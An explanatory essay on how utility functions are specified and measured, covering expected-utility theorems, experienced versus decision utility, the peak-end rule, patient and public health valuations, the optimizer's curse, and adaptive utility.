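# How utility functions are specified when the values of outcomes are not known in advance

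## What a utility function is and where its numbers come from

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit her beliefs and desires. Its central tool is the utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The agent can then rank her options by expected utility, the average of the numbers for an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Game theory uses the same tool for situations where each agent's result also depends on the others' choices. In the standard theory, the numbers come from the agent's preferences, especially those among risky options.

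An outcome is everything the agent cares about that results from a choice. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, called outcomes "consequences" and said they could include money, health, friends' approval, other people's well-being and anything else the person choosing might care about.

Utility differs from money even when only money is at stake. Savage retells an eighteenth-century example from the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, in which a pauper has a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average, yet nobody would think him a fool for selling it at 9,000. Bernoulli's explanation was that an extra ducat matters less the more ducats one has, and he suggested the logarithm of wealth as a rough measure of its value to its owner. If the pauper already owns 100 ducats, the logarithmic rule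 makes the gamble as good as a certain fortune of about 1,418 ducats (the square root of 100 × 20,100), so he should sell at any price above about 1,318. But Bernoulli assumed, without justifying it, that people maximise the average of this quantity. It remained unclear until the twentieth century why they would maximise the average and what the quantity measures.

### From an ordering to a scale

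The modern answer starts from preference. An agent weakly prefers one option to another if she regards it as at least as good. Her preferences are complete if she can compare any two options, and transitive if, whenever she finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A. A standard defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who would swap A for B and B for C, and would then pay to swap C for A, ends with what she started with, less the payment.

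When there are finitely many options, complete and transitive preferences are enough to rank them and assign higher numbers to better options. The resulting ordinal utility function represents only the order of the options, so averaging its numbers is meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with two pairs of prizes, one with ordinal utilities 2 and 4 and the other with 0 and 5. With an even chance of each prize, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. Relabeling the 5 as 10 keeps the prizes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, above the first. Early in the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that choices among sure things could yield only an order, and according to Savage, almost all economists came to agree.

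Lotteries supply what is missing. A lottery, in this literature, is any option that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose a woman is choosing among three holidays and likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. Set the utility of Cardiff at 1 and that of Amsterdam at 0. Offer her Bangkok for certain or else a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens at 70%, the utility of Bangkok is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Had she been indifferent already at 10%, Bangkok would have been barely better than Amsterdam in her eyes. (Real people's answers to such questions have biases of their own, a problem for anyone who tries to measure utilities in practice.)

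This procedure produces a cardinal utility function, in which the relative sizes of the gaps between numbers are meaningful as well as their order. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 3.8, which is still 70% of the way up. Each utility on the second scale is four times the first plus one. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant is called a positive affine transformation. It is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and it leaves every preference over gambles unchanged. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a utility of zero does not mean "worthless", and an outcome with utility 0.8 is not twice as good as one with 0.4. The numbers also can't be compared between people. Two travellers with the same preferences over these holidays and every lottery among them get the same numbers, even if one would love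 Cardiff and the other finds it merely the least bad of the three.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The calibration takes for granted that the woman judges a lottery by its expected utility. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, replaced that assumption with four conditions on preferences among lotteries:

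- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: her comparisons never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, she also finds a given chance of B at least as good as the same chance of A, when the rest of the lottery is identical in both cases.

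They proved that an agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique up to a positive affine transformation. The holiday example shows why. Once the two end points have numbers, the indifference point of 70% fixes the number for Bangkok, and any other function that fits her preferences must put Bangkok at the same fraction of the distance between the end points.

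Two of the conditions have drawn steady criticism. One is continuity, which rules out outcomes of infinite value or disvalue. Many people say that no chance of winning ten dollars would make them risk their lives. Savage replied that anyone who crosses a street to greet a friend accepts a small risk of death for a small reward, which is hard to dispute as a description of how people behave.

Independence has the more serious problem, which the French economist Maurice Allais raised in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version uses 100 numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain sum. The second choice is between a lottery in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 pay $2,500, with the rest paying nothing in each. Many of the same people now take the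 $2,500 gamble. If u is utility and u($0) is 0, the first choice implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both. One response is to call the pattern a mistake. Another is to save the theorem by describing outcomes more finely, so that "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for sure" has a different utility from plain "nothing".

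### Deriving probabilities as well

Most decisions, unlike lotteries, do not come with given probabilities. Savage therefore described the problem in terms of states of the world, which are complete descriptions of whatever the agent is uncertain about, and acts, which assign an outcome to each state. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten.

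| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | five-egg omelet |

Savage started only from an agent's preferences over acts and inferred her beliefs from how she bets. If she would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails, she thinks heads more likely. Savage assumed that the world can be divided into events as improbable as one likes, for instance by adding a long run of coin tosses to the description. Comparing the event that the egg is rotten with ever finer sets of toss sequences narrows its probability to a single number. Once events have probabilities, acts behave like lotteries, and utilities can be calibrated much as before. Savage's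 theorem is that preferences satisfying his postulates determine exactly one probability function, together with a utility function unique up to a positive affine transformation, such that the agent prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

The best known of Savage's postulates is the sure-thing principle, which is related to independence: if two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states should not affect the choice between them. Another postulate, state neutrality, bears more directly on what an outcome is. Under state neutrality, learning which state obtains never reverses a preference between outcomes. Savage considered an apparent counterexample, in which someone going to a picnic buys a bathing suit rather than a tennis racket but would reverse the choice on learning that there was no water nearby. He answered that the outcomes are things like "a refreshing swim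 with friends" or sitting on a beach with a useless racket, not owning a bathing suit.

In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann gave a shorter derivation of probabilities and utilities from preferences. They used two kinds of gamble, which *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* (2025), a set of lecture notes, describes as roulette lotteries, whose chances are known, and horse races, which have no chances that everyone accepts. An act assigns a spin of the wheel to each possible winner of the race, and the spin decides the prize. Suppose the agent's preferences over acts satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, the agent is not indifferent among all acts, and the agent ranks the prizes the same way whichever horse wins. The preferences then again determine one probability function and a utility function unique up to a positive affine transformation. For example, suppose the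 traveller holds a ticket that sends her to Cardiff if the horse Red wins and to Amsterdam otherwise. If she is indifferent between this ticket and a wheel that gives a 40% chance of Cardiff and a 60% chance of Amsterdam, her probability for Red is 0.4. The method works with only two horses, whereas Savage needed infinitely many states, but it assumes that the agent already accepts the chances on the wheel.

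Both derivations assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Suppose the traveller gives Red a probability of only 0.25, but the difference between Cardiff and Amsterdam would matter twice as much to her if Red won. Red then has a weight of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 against 0.75 for the rest of the field. This is the same ratio as 0.4 to 0.6, so she makes exactly the same choices as before. Under the theorem, her probability for Red is still 0.4. Her preferences alone cannot show whether her probability is 0.4, or whether it is 0.25 and the difference between the cities matters twice as much to her if Red wins.

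### Summary or cause

All three theorems derive numbers from preferences, but people who accept the mathematics still disagree about what the numbers represent. On one view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls formalism, a utility function is only a convenient way to write preferences down. On the rival view, psychological realism, a utility function measures something in the agent, such as how strongly she desires an outcome or how good she thinks it is.

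In economics the first view often goes with the idea that preferences are just patterns of choice. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strong version of this in 2008 under the name "mindless economics". They held that choices are the only admissible evidence, and that two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List replied in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016) that no science permanently fixes what counts as evidence, and that theories routinely go beyond their evidence, as when archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived. By the same reasoning, an economist who explains a trip to a café by a preference for coffee and a belief about where to find it is describing real states of mind, and what people say is also evidence of those states. Their argument allows utilities to be mental quantities,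 but leaves open whether the function in the theorem measures one.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that being able to represent an agent as having certain utilities does not show that the agent has them. A bank machine can be represented as a tireless human teller, but it is still a machine. In another example, Sherlock Holmes is hit on the head and acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences, in the sense of his dispositions to act, stay the same. The theorem still assigns him his old utilities, though he now wants the opposite. An opponent can reply that such a mind is impossible, but that is a psychological claim that the mathematics does not support.

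This disagreement affects what it could mean for an agent not to know her own utility. If utility summarises her dispositions to choose, she can fail to know it only by failing to predict how she would choose, or by having no settled disposition. If utility measures an attitude behind her choices, she can choose firmly and consistently and still be wrong about how much she wants something. Savage leaned towards the first view. He thought it important that a person's decisions, not her answers to introspective questions, settle what she prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists now take preference to be a judgement that explains choice, which is closer to the second view.

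### Utilities in a game

Von Neumann and Morgenstern developed their theory of utility as a digression in a book about games, and it is in games that utilities are most often given without explanation. For example, suppose two hunters, Ann and Ben, must each decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare without knowing what the other will do. Catching the stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. The table, called a payoff matrix, lists Ann's utility first in each cell and Ben's second.

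| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Ann hunts stag | 1, 1 | 0, 0.7 |
| Ann hunts hare | 0.7, 0 | 0.7, 0.7 |

These entries are utilities, not amounts of meat. The 0.7 means that Ann is indifferent between a certain hare and a 70% chance of her share of a stag, with nothing otherwise. She should therefore go for the stag only if she thinks Ben is at least 70% likely to do the same. She could not have worked out this threshold from a ranking of the three results alone. Rescaling Ann's numbers to, say, 5, 3.8 and 1 does not change the threshold, and although both hunters have a 1 in the top left cell, this does not mean that they enjoy the stag equally. In the simplest games, each player also knows every number in the table, including the other player's.

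### What the standard theory takes for granted

Savage's table has a column for every state and an outcome in every cell, so anyone using it must be able to list every state and outcome. Taken literally, his theory requires a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of her life and choose one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous". He meant the theory for "small worlds", limited problems that a person can consider separately from the rest of life, and he admitted that he could give no general rule for choosing them. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that modern followers apply the theory everywhere despite this restriction.

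The agent must also have complete preferences over everything on the list, and know what they are. Completeness is plausible for investment portfolios, but much less plausible for a choice between making two more people literate and enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. Many philosophers require only that an agent's preferences could be completed without contradiction, in which case several utility functions may fit them equally well. Savage considered doing without completeness but guessed that this would be unproductive.

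Finally, an outcome has the same utility before the choice and after it, so getting the outcome never brings a surprise about its value. Savage dealt with apparent exceptions by dividing states more finely. If the cook is unsure whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, Savage splits each state into one where it does and one where it doesn't, so the cook's ignorance becomes ordinary uncertainty about the world. In another of his examples, a man named Jones must choose between a sedan and a convertible. Neither car is a true outcome, because its worth to Jones depends on future holidays, illnesses and prices, and Savage conceded that a consequence in the strict sense is "an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated". Suppose Jones buys the convertible and finds he dislikes driving it. The theorist can say there were two possible outcomes, a convertible Jones enjoys and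 one he does not, and Jones was unsure which he would get. That works if Jones could have said beforehand what each would be worth to him.

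## Values fixed before a choice and values rated afterwards

Jones may value a convertible differently before he buys it and after he has driven it for a year. He may have guessed wrong about what it would be worth to him. The two values may also differ because the first was the price he was willing to pay and the second is a report of how much he enjoyed the car. If he bought it to annoy his brother and expected to dislike driving it, a low enjoyment rating would not mean that he had guessed wrong.

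### Four meanings of utility

The eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" for pleasure and pain, and nineteenth-century economists kept his meaning. Their successors gradually replaced it with the modern one, in which an observer infers utility from choices and then uses it to explain them. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, argued that both quantities are real, that researchers can measure both, and that they often come apart. Their vocabulary, slightly simplified, has four terms:

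- Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a choice, which an observer infers from what the agent chooses.
- Predicted utility is how good or bad the agent expects the outcome to feel.
- Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels while she lives through it.
- Remembered utility is how good or bad she later judges the episode to have been.

Their first example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

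Two distinctions run through the list, and they are easy to confuse. A person can value an outcome before it happens (ex ante) or once it is known (ex post). The valuation can also measure either the outcome's weight in a choice or the quality of a feeling. Jones could give an answer for every cell of this table:

| | Weight in a choice | Felt quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before he owns the car | The most he would pay for it | How much he expects to enjoy driving it (predicted utility) |
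| While he owns it | The least he would sell it for | How much he is enjoying this drive (experienced utility) |
| After he has sold it | Whether he would buy the same model again | How much he thinks he enjoyed it (remembered utility) |

Everything in the middle column is decision utility. If Jones paid a high price for the car and later says he got little pleasure from it, the car is at the top of one column and the bottom of the other. That alone doesn't show that he predicted badly.

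### Adding up moments

Economists dropped experienced utility for two reasons. They thought that nobody could observe another person's feelings, and that nobody needed to, since rational people who want to enjoy themselves will choose what they enjoy. Kahneman and colleagues replied to the first point that psychologists already measure private sensations such as loudness and warmth. People's reports of loudness rise with the physical intensity of a sound in an orderly way that is similar from person to person. The same is true of the pleasure of drinking sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks. Facial expressions and other bodily signs provide a partial check on these reports.

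Feelings also have a natural zero. If someone puts one hand in warm water and the other in slightly warmer water, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold, and this neutral feeling is the same at both temperatures. Kahneman and colleagues likewise treat "neither pleasant nor unpleasant" as a constant feeling that different circumstances can produce. This natural zero distinguishes experienced utility from the utilities of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which have an arbitrary zero.

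The basic measurement is instant utility, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a single moment is, ideally as the person reports it at the time. Plotting instant utility against time gives a utility profile. Most outcomes last a while, so the theory needs a rule for getting from the profile to a single number, the total utility of the episode. Kahneman and colleagues impose three conditions:

- Adding a neutral stretch to a profile leaves its total utility unchanged.
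- Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of a profile with a part that has higher total utility raises the total for the whole.

They proved that, given a technical assumption about continuity, these conditions hold if and only if total utility ranks profiles by an integral over time:

U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and assigns zero to a neutral moment. The function v is needed because a discomfort rating of 8 may be worse than a rating of 4 without being twice as bad. It is unique up to multiplication by a positive number, so ratios of its values are meaningful. The ratings can be integrated directly, without v, if it is also true that raising instant utility by the same amount, for the same length of time, in each of two profiles never changes which is better.

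Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) illustrate the idea with a course of painful daily injections. Going from seven injections to nine adds the pain of two injections. The rule trades off intensity against duration, so an episode with ten minutes of pleasure and thirty minutes of pain is good overall only if the pleasure is on average more than three times as intense as the pain, measured by v.

Two consequences matter for the experiments. The order of the moments doesn't affect how good an episode is, because only the time spent at each level counts. Adding a stretch that is unpleasant throughout can never make an episode better, a principle called temporal monotonicity.

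The third condition is the easiest to doubt, because it treats the parts of an episode as separable. Whether a strenuous walk is better than an afternoon with a book depends on whether the morning was spent playing tennis or sitting at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues accept this example but reply that their condition applies to feelings, not activities. If a morning of tennis makes the walk exhausting, instant utility during the walk is lower, and the integral already includes that effect. Savage did something similar when he redescribed the outcomes of the picnic. With this approach, someone choosing in advance can't put a value on the walk without first working out what will come before it and how that will change the way it feels.

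The theory is also time-neutral, meaning that an hour of a given feeling counts the same whether it comes tomorrow or in twenty years. Economists usually allow people to give less weight to the distant future, which Kahneman and colleagues think makes sense only from the viewpoint of someone choosing at a particular moment. Their theory applies where "a separate value judgment" has made feelings a relevant standard. They think this is true of some human outcomes but not all, and they don't claim that feelings are all that matters.

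### What people remember

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier study in which people judged another person's discomfort. They saw ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly given every five minutes during something unpleasant, such as loud drilling. They judged 2-5-8 much worse than 2-5-8-4, although the second sequence is the first plus five more minutes of discomfort. If the ratings can be added, the first comes to 75 rating-minutes and the second to 95. But the average of the worst and last ratings is 8 for the first and 6 for the second, which matches people's judgements. Those two ratings accounted for 94% of the variance in the judgements, and duration for only another 3%.

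Psychologists call this pattern the peak-end rule, and they call the small role of duration "duration neglect". People judge their own experiences in much the same way. Fredrickson and Kahneman showed participants sixteen short plotless films, half pleasant (such as one of a coral reef) and half unpleasant (such as one of an amputation). Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and another of about two minutes. Participants moved a slider to show how they felt as they watched, and rated each film afterwards. The average of the peak and final slider readings correlated with the later ratings at 0.77 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. With that average held constant, the correlations between duration and the later ratings were 0.06 and −0.02.

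Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same thing in a Toronto hospital. Patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, reported their discomfort every minute and later rated the total pain. The later ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak-end average and 0.03 with duration, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes. The doctors' views on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were also almost unrelated to how long the procedure took. For 53 patients, an observer estimated the discomfort instead, and the peak-end average still predicted the patients' later ratings.

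In a second study, with 682 patients, Redelmeier and Kahneman randomly chose half to have the instrument left in place for about a minute after the examination ended. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than what came before. The group that had the extra minute rated the whole procedure significantly better than the other group did. The researchers hoped that a less unpleasant memory would make people more willing to come back for another examination.

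The cold-water experiment tested whether such memories also affect choices. Kahneman and colleagues recruited 32 male students at the University of California. In the short trial, each student held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenters raised the temperature to about 15°C. Half the students had the long trial first. Each student used a dial to report discomfort from 0 to 14, and the average after 60 seconds was about 8.4 in both trials. During the extra 30 seconds, the average fell by 2.65 points, but most of the students still felt distinct discomfort.

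When the students then chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one, which nobody who wanted as little pain as possible would have done. Among the 21 whose discomfort had fallen by at least two points, 17 chose it. Of the other 11, who had felt little or no relief, five chose it. The peak-end rule predicts this difference, because for those 11 the two trials were about equally painful at their worst moment and at the end. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

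The students seem to have compared two memories and chosen the one they disliked less. Most of them reported, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. They generally knew which trial had lasted longer but hardly used that knowledge, and one muttered that "the choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Their choice would not have been a mistake if they had been willing to suffer a little more for a better memory, but Kahneman and colleagues found no sign of this in what the students said. In unpublished experiments by the same group, people who compared descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side almost always chose the short one.

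These were short, simple episodes that people endured passively, and Kahneman and colleagues did not suggest that people always ignore duration. A later meta-analysis, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), supported the main finding. It found a large peak-end effect that held across the conditions examined and was stronger than the effect of duration.

Repeating an experience may not help people correct their choices, because they learn largely from how they remember it. In another experiment, people heard an unpleasant noise for ten seconds, and then the same noise followed by four quieter seconds. They tended to prefer the longer version, and still did at the end of a series of ten choices. When researchers can only ask people afterwards, Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, then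 combining the answers.

### What people predict

Ratings made in advance can also be wrong. Psychologists call the prediction of one's own future feelings affective forecasting. In two experiments by Kahneman and Jackie Snell, people repeatedly ate ice cream or low-fat yogurt, or listened to music, for a week. They could not predict how their enjoyment would change. Most people do not realise how much familiarity alone can increase enjoyment. They are also surprised to learn that people with paraplegia are not always miserable and that lottery winners are not especially happy.

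One explanation is that people imagine the change and overlook the state that follows. Asked about life with paraplegia, they think of the day of the accident, when what matters is the thousands of ordinary days afterwards. Another is projection bias, the tendency to assume that future tastes will be more like present ones than they will be. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin modelled this in 2003 as a weighted average:

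predicted utility = (1 − a) × utility in the future state + a × utility in the present state

Let a be the weight, from 0 to 1, that a person gives her current tastes when she predicts her future ones. If a is 0, she predicts correctly, and if it is 1, she assumes that her tastes will not change. Suppose a hungry shopper is buying a sandwich for tomorrow afternoon. It would be worth 10 to her now, but it will be worth 2 after tomorrow's lunch. If a is 0.5, she predicts 6, halfway between the two, and buys too much food.

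Better predictions of experienced utility may not bring decision utility into line with it. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, report a test in which Peter Ubel and his colleagues asked people to recall good and bad events from their own past, and to consider whether their feelings about them had faded and whether they had expected that. Afterwards, people rated the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg more highly. But a further study found that the exercise had no significant effect on how much life people would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid such conditions.

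### Patients and the public

Health economists have studied these differences closely because their field depends on putting numbers on states of health. They often measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction. The fraction comes from people's valuations, which depend on whether they have the condition or are imagining it.

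Boyd, Sutherland and colleagues (1990), in *Whose Utilities for Decision Analysis?*, compared how five groups valued life with a colostomy, an operation after which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen. The groups were patients who had received a colostomy for rectal cancer, patients who had received radiotherapy for the same disease and had no colostomy, specialist doctors, and two groups of healthy people. The patients with colostomies and the doctors gave the condition significantly higher utilities than the patients without one. When the researchers applied the different groups' utilities to a simplified choice between surgery and radiotherapy, the expected value of each treatment changed substantially.

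In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues tested whether inexperience explains how people without a colostomy value life with one. They surveyed 195 people who had had a colostomy, 100 of whom had since had it reversed, and 567 members of the public. Everyone answered a time trade-off question, which asks how much of their remaining life people would give up to be healthy for the rest of it. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and about as low as the public. Former patients had lived with one, so lack of experience can't explain their answers. The researchers suggest that former patients may have relied on a theory of how a colostomy affects people instead of recalling their own lives accurately. Former patients may also have been better placed to judge, because they had known both conditions more recently than anyone else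 in the study.

Current patients' answers about their feelings also conflict with their answers about choices. Loewenstein and Ubel report that colostomy patients had moods similar to those of other people. Yet when asked to imagine having ten years to live, the median patient would have given up 18 of the 120 months to have normal bowel function, which implies a utility of 102/120, or 0.85. In an older study, many kidney patients on dialysis would have given up more than half their remaining years for healthy kidneys. But when Jason Riis and colleagues used handheld computers to ask dialysis patients and healthy people about their moods at random moments for a week, they found only small differences between the two groups.

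Some of these gaps might come from the way people use rating scales. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006) point out in *It must be awful for them* that people rating a condition must also decide what the numbers mean. A patient who has seen worse might call her life an 80 when a healthy person would call the same life a 60. Such differences do occur; older people, for instance, have a different idea of "perfect health" from younger people. To see how much these differences matter, Loewenstein, Ubel and colleagues asked people with and without diabetes or emphysema to rate 26 other circumstances, from dandruff and a long commute to quadriplegia. If the patients had shifted their whole scale, they should have rated these circumstances higher too. They did not, and they also ranked their own condition as less severe relative to the others, which a shift in the scale could not produce.

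The same researchers tested whether patients might be reporting more happiness than they felt. They telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and told half of them that the call came from their clinic, and the other half only that it came from researchers at a local university. Both groups reported the same satisfaction with life. This result and the mood recordings make it likely that most of the adaptation is real.

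### Whose ratings should guide health policy

In 2008, Loewenstein and Ubel described a British system in which decisions about new drugs drew on the choices of the general public, who said how much money or time they would give up to be rid of various conditions. Dolan and Kahneman (2008) argued in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health* that this was a mistake. They thought that decision utility was unlikely to reveal much about what different experiences are like, and that economists should develop measures of experienced utility instead.

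When patients rate life with a condition higher than the public does, using the patients' ratings makes extending their lives look more valuable and curing them look less valuable. Suppose the public gives life with a colostomy a weight of 0.6 and patients give it 0.85. A treatment that reverses the colostomy for ten years is then worth 4 QALYs on the public's ratings and 1.5 on the patients'. A drug that keeps someone with a colostomy alive for another ten years is worth 6 QALYs on the public's ratings and 8.5 on the patients'.

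Loewenstein and Ubel's main objection to relying on experienced utility is that, if mood were the only measure, curing people who have adapted to a condition would be worth almost nothing. A government that used this measure strictly might spend very little on preventing spinal injuries, because people adapt to them so well. They argue that people also care about things that barely affect their average mood, such as being able to do what they want, understanding the world, and having a meaningful life. A wine expert may enjoy an ordinary glass less than a novice does but still not want to lose her expertise.

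A defender of experienced utility can answer that patients' choices also depend on predictions. A man who would give up 18 months of life to get rid of his colostomy may be overestimating how much happier he would be without it, just as healthy people overestimate how unhappy they would be with one. The adaptation exercise is evidence against this answer, at least for healthy people, because correcting their expectations did not change their choices. Many of them seem to want to avoid disability for reasons that have little to do with mood.

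Loewenstein and Ubel also doubt that a life is worth the sum of its moments. They cite a study in which participants compared two patients who died at 70 after a month in intensive care. One patient's final month was better in a single respect, such as less pain or more control over treatment. Participants shortened that patient's life until the two lives seemed equally good, and the median participant took off more than seven months. This may show that people rightly care about how a life ends, but one would expect the same result if they judged lives by the peak-end rule, as the students judged the cold water. Whether the preference is a mistake depends on whether a good ending has value of its own.

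In *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* (2013), the legal scholar Matthew Adler similarly distinguishes how far people's preferences are satisfied from the quality of their mental states. People have preferences about things outside their own minds, such as what happens to their children after they die, so a happiness survey is poor evidence of whether they are getting what they want. According to OHE's *QALYs versus Experience* (2008), a summary of his lecture to Britain's Office of Health Economics, Kahneman himself saw good grounds for measuring both decision and experienced utility, and for asking both patients and the public, because no single measure is enough. Loewenstein and Ubel likewise recommend a combination that varies with the case. That seems right, but it leaves officials without a rule for what to do when the measures conflict.

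### Why good estimates still disappoint

So far the errors have all been biases, in which people's ratings are wrong in a predictable direction. But a person whose advance ratings are right on average should still expect to be disappointed by what she chooses. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows why. Suppose Jones is now considering three cars that would be equally good for him, each with a true value of 0. He test-drives each one and estimates its value. His estimates are independent, and each has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so he is as likely to rate a car too high as too low. He then buys the car with the highest estimate.

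The highest estimate is below 0 only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. On average, it is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. The car is worth 0, so Jones should expect to be disappointed by about 0.85, even though none of his estimates was biased. This happens because he is more likely to choose a car when he has overrated it. With ten equally good cars, the expected disappointment would be about 1.54. By the same reasoning, the car he rates lowest is likely to be better than he thinks.

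The effect is smaller when one option really is better than the rest, because Jones then needs less luck to pick it. Smith and Winkler calculated the size of the effect for three options with evenly spaced true values. In a correction of 2007, they replaced some of their original figures, which had understated the disappointment:

| Distance between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
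|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The optimizer's curse complicates any comparison between ratings made before and after a choice. If people are less happy with their purchases than they expected to be, this need not mean that they are bad at predicting their feelings or that their tastes have changed. Selection alone would produce the same result. It can't so easily explain why healthy people underrate life with a disability, since the researchers chose which conditions to ask about, and random errors should largely cancel out across hundreds of people. (The winner's curse in auctions is a relative of this effect that involves other bidders' information.)

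Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with what one already believed. Suppose that before the test drives Jones expects a car of this kind to have a value of m, with a variance of p, and that his estimate x has an error variance of e. If both are normally distributed, his revised estimate is

(p × x + e × m) / (p + e)

This pulls each estimate towards m, more strongly when the estimate is less reliable. If Jones's prior beliefs are accurate, the car with the highest revised estimate will be worth, on average, what he expects. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) reports a simulation of 10,000 experiments. Among the statistically significant results, the unadjusted estimates were too high on average, and the adjusted ones were not. But the simulation used a correct prior, and someone facing an unfamiliar outcome may have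 little basis for one. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to estimate the chosen option's value accurately or to minimise regret.

If all the estimates are equally reliable and the prior is the same for each option, the adjustment lowers Jones's expectations without changing his choice. Otherwise it can also change his choice. Suppose he expects cars in general to be worth 5 to him, with a variance of 4. He gives a familiar sedan an 8, with an error variance of 1, and an unfamiliar convertible a 10, with an error variance of 12. The revised estimates are 7.4 for the sedan and 6.25 for the convertible, so he should buy the sedan.

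## Treating one's own utility function as uncertain

When Jones revises his estimates, he treats each car's worth to him as an unknown quantity about which he has a prior belief and some evidence. Adaptive utility theory treats an agent's whole utility function this way. The agent assigns a probability to each of several utility functions that might be hers, and revises the probabilities as she learns what she likes. The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced the theory in the 1970s. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Adaptive Utility*, point out that decision theory usually lets new information change an agent's probabilities but not her utilities. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, worked on the theory's foundations, which Cyert and DeGroot had mostly not addressed.

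### Candidate utility functions

Houlding's main example is a woman buying fruit for lunch. She has eaten many apples but never a banana. She can look at the banana, smell it and ask her friends about it, but she can't taste it before she buys it.

Her uncertainty is about a quantity θ (theta), which Houlding calls her state of mind. Each value of θ stands for one set of preferences she might turn out to have, and u(r|θ) is the utility of outcome r if θ is the true value. Her adaptive utility for r is the average of these candidates, weighted by her beliefs:

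adaptive utility of r = Σ P(θ) × u(r|θ)

Suppose an apple is worth 0.6 to her, and she thinks it equally likely that a banana is worth 1 or 0.

| | She likes bananas (probability 0.5) | She dislikes them (probability 0.5) | Adaptive utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Banana | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The average makes sense only if a given number means the same thing in both columns. Utility functions that meet this condition are called commensurable.

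The state of the world determines which outcome the agent gets, and her state of mind determines how much that outcome is worth to her. The two can be correlated. Houlding imagines a shop that sells either carrot cake or sponge cake each day. If the owner is good at guessing what the day's customers will like, a woman who thinks she probably prefers carrot cake should also think the shop is more likely to be selling it.

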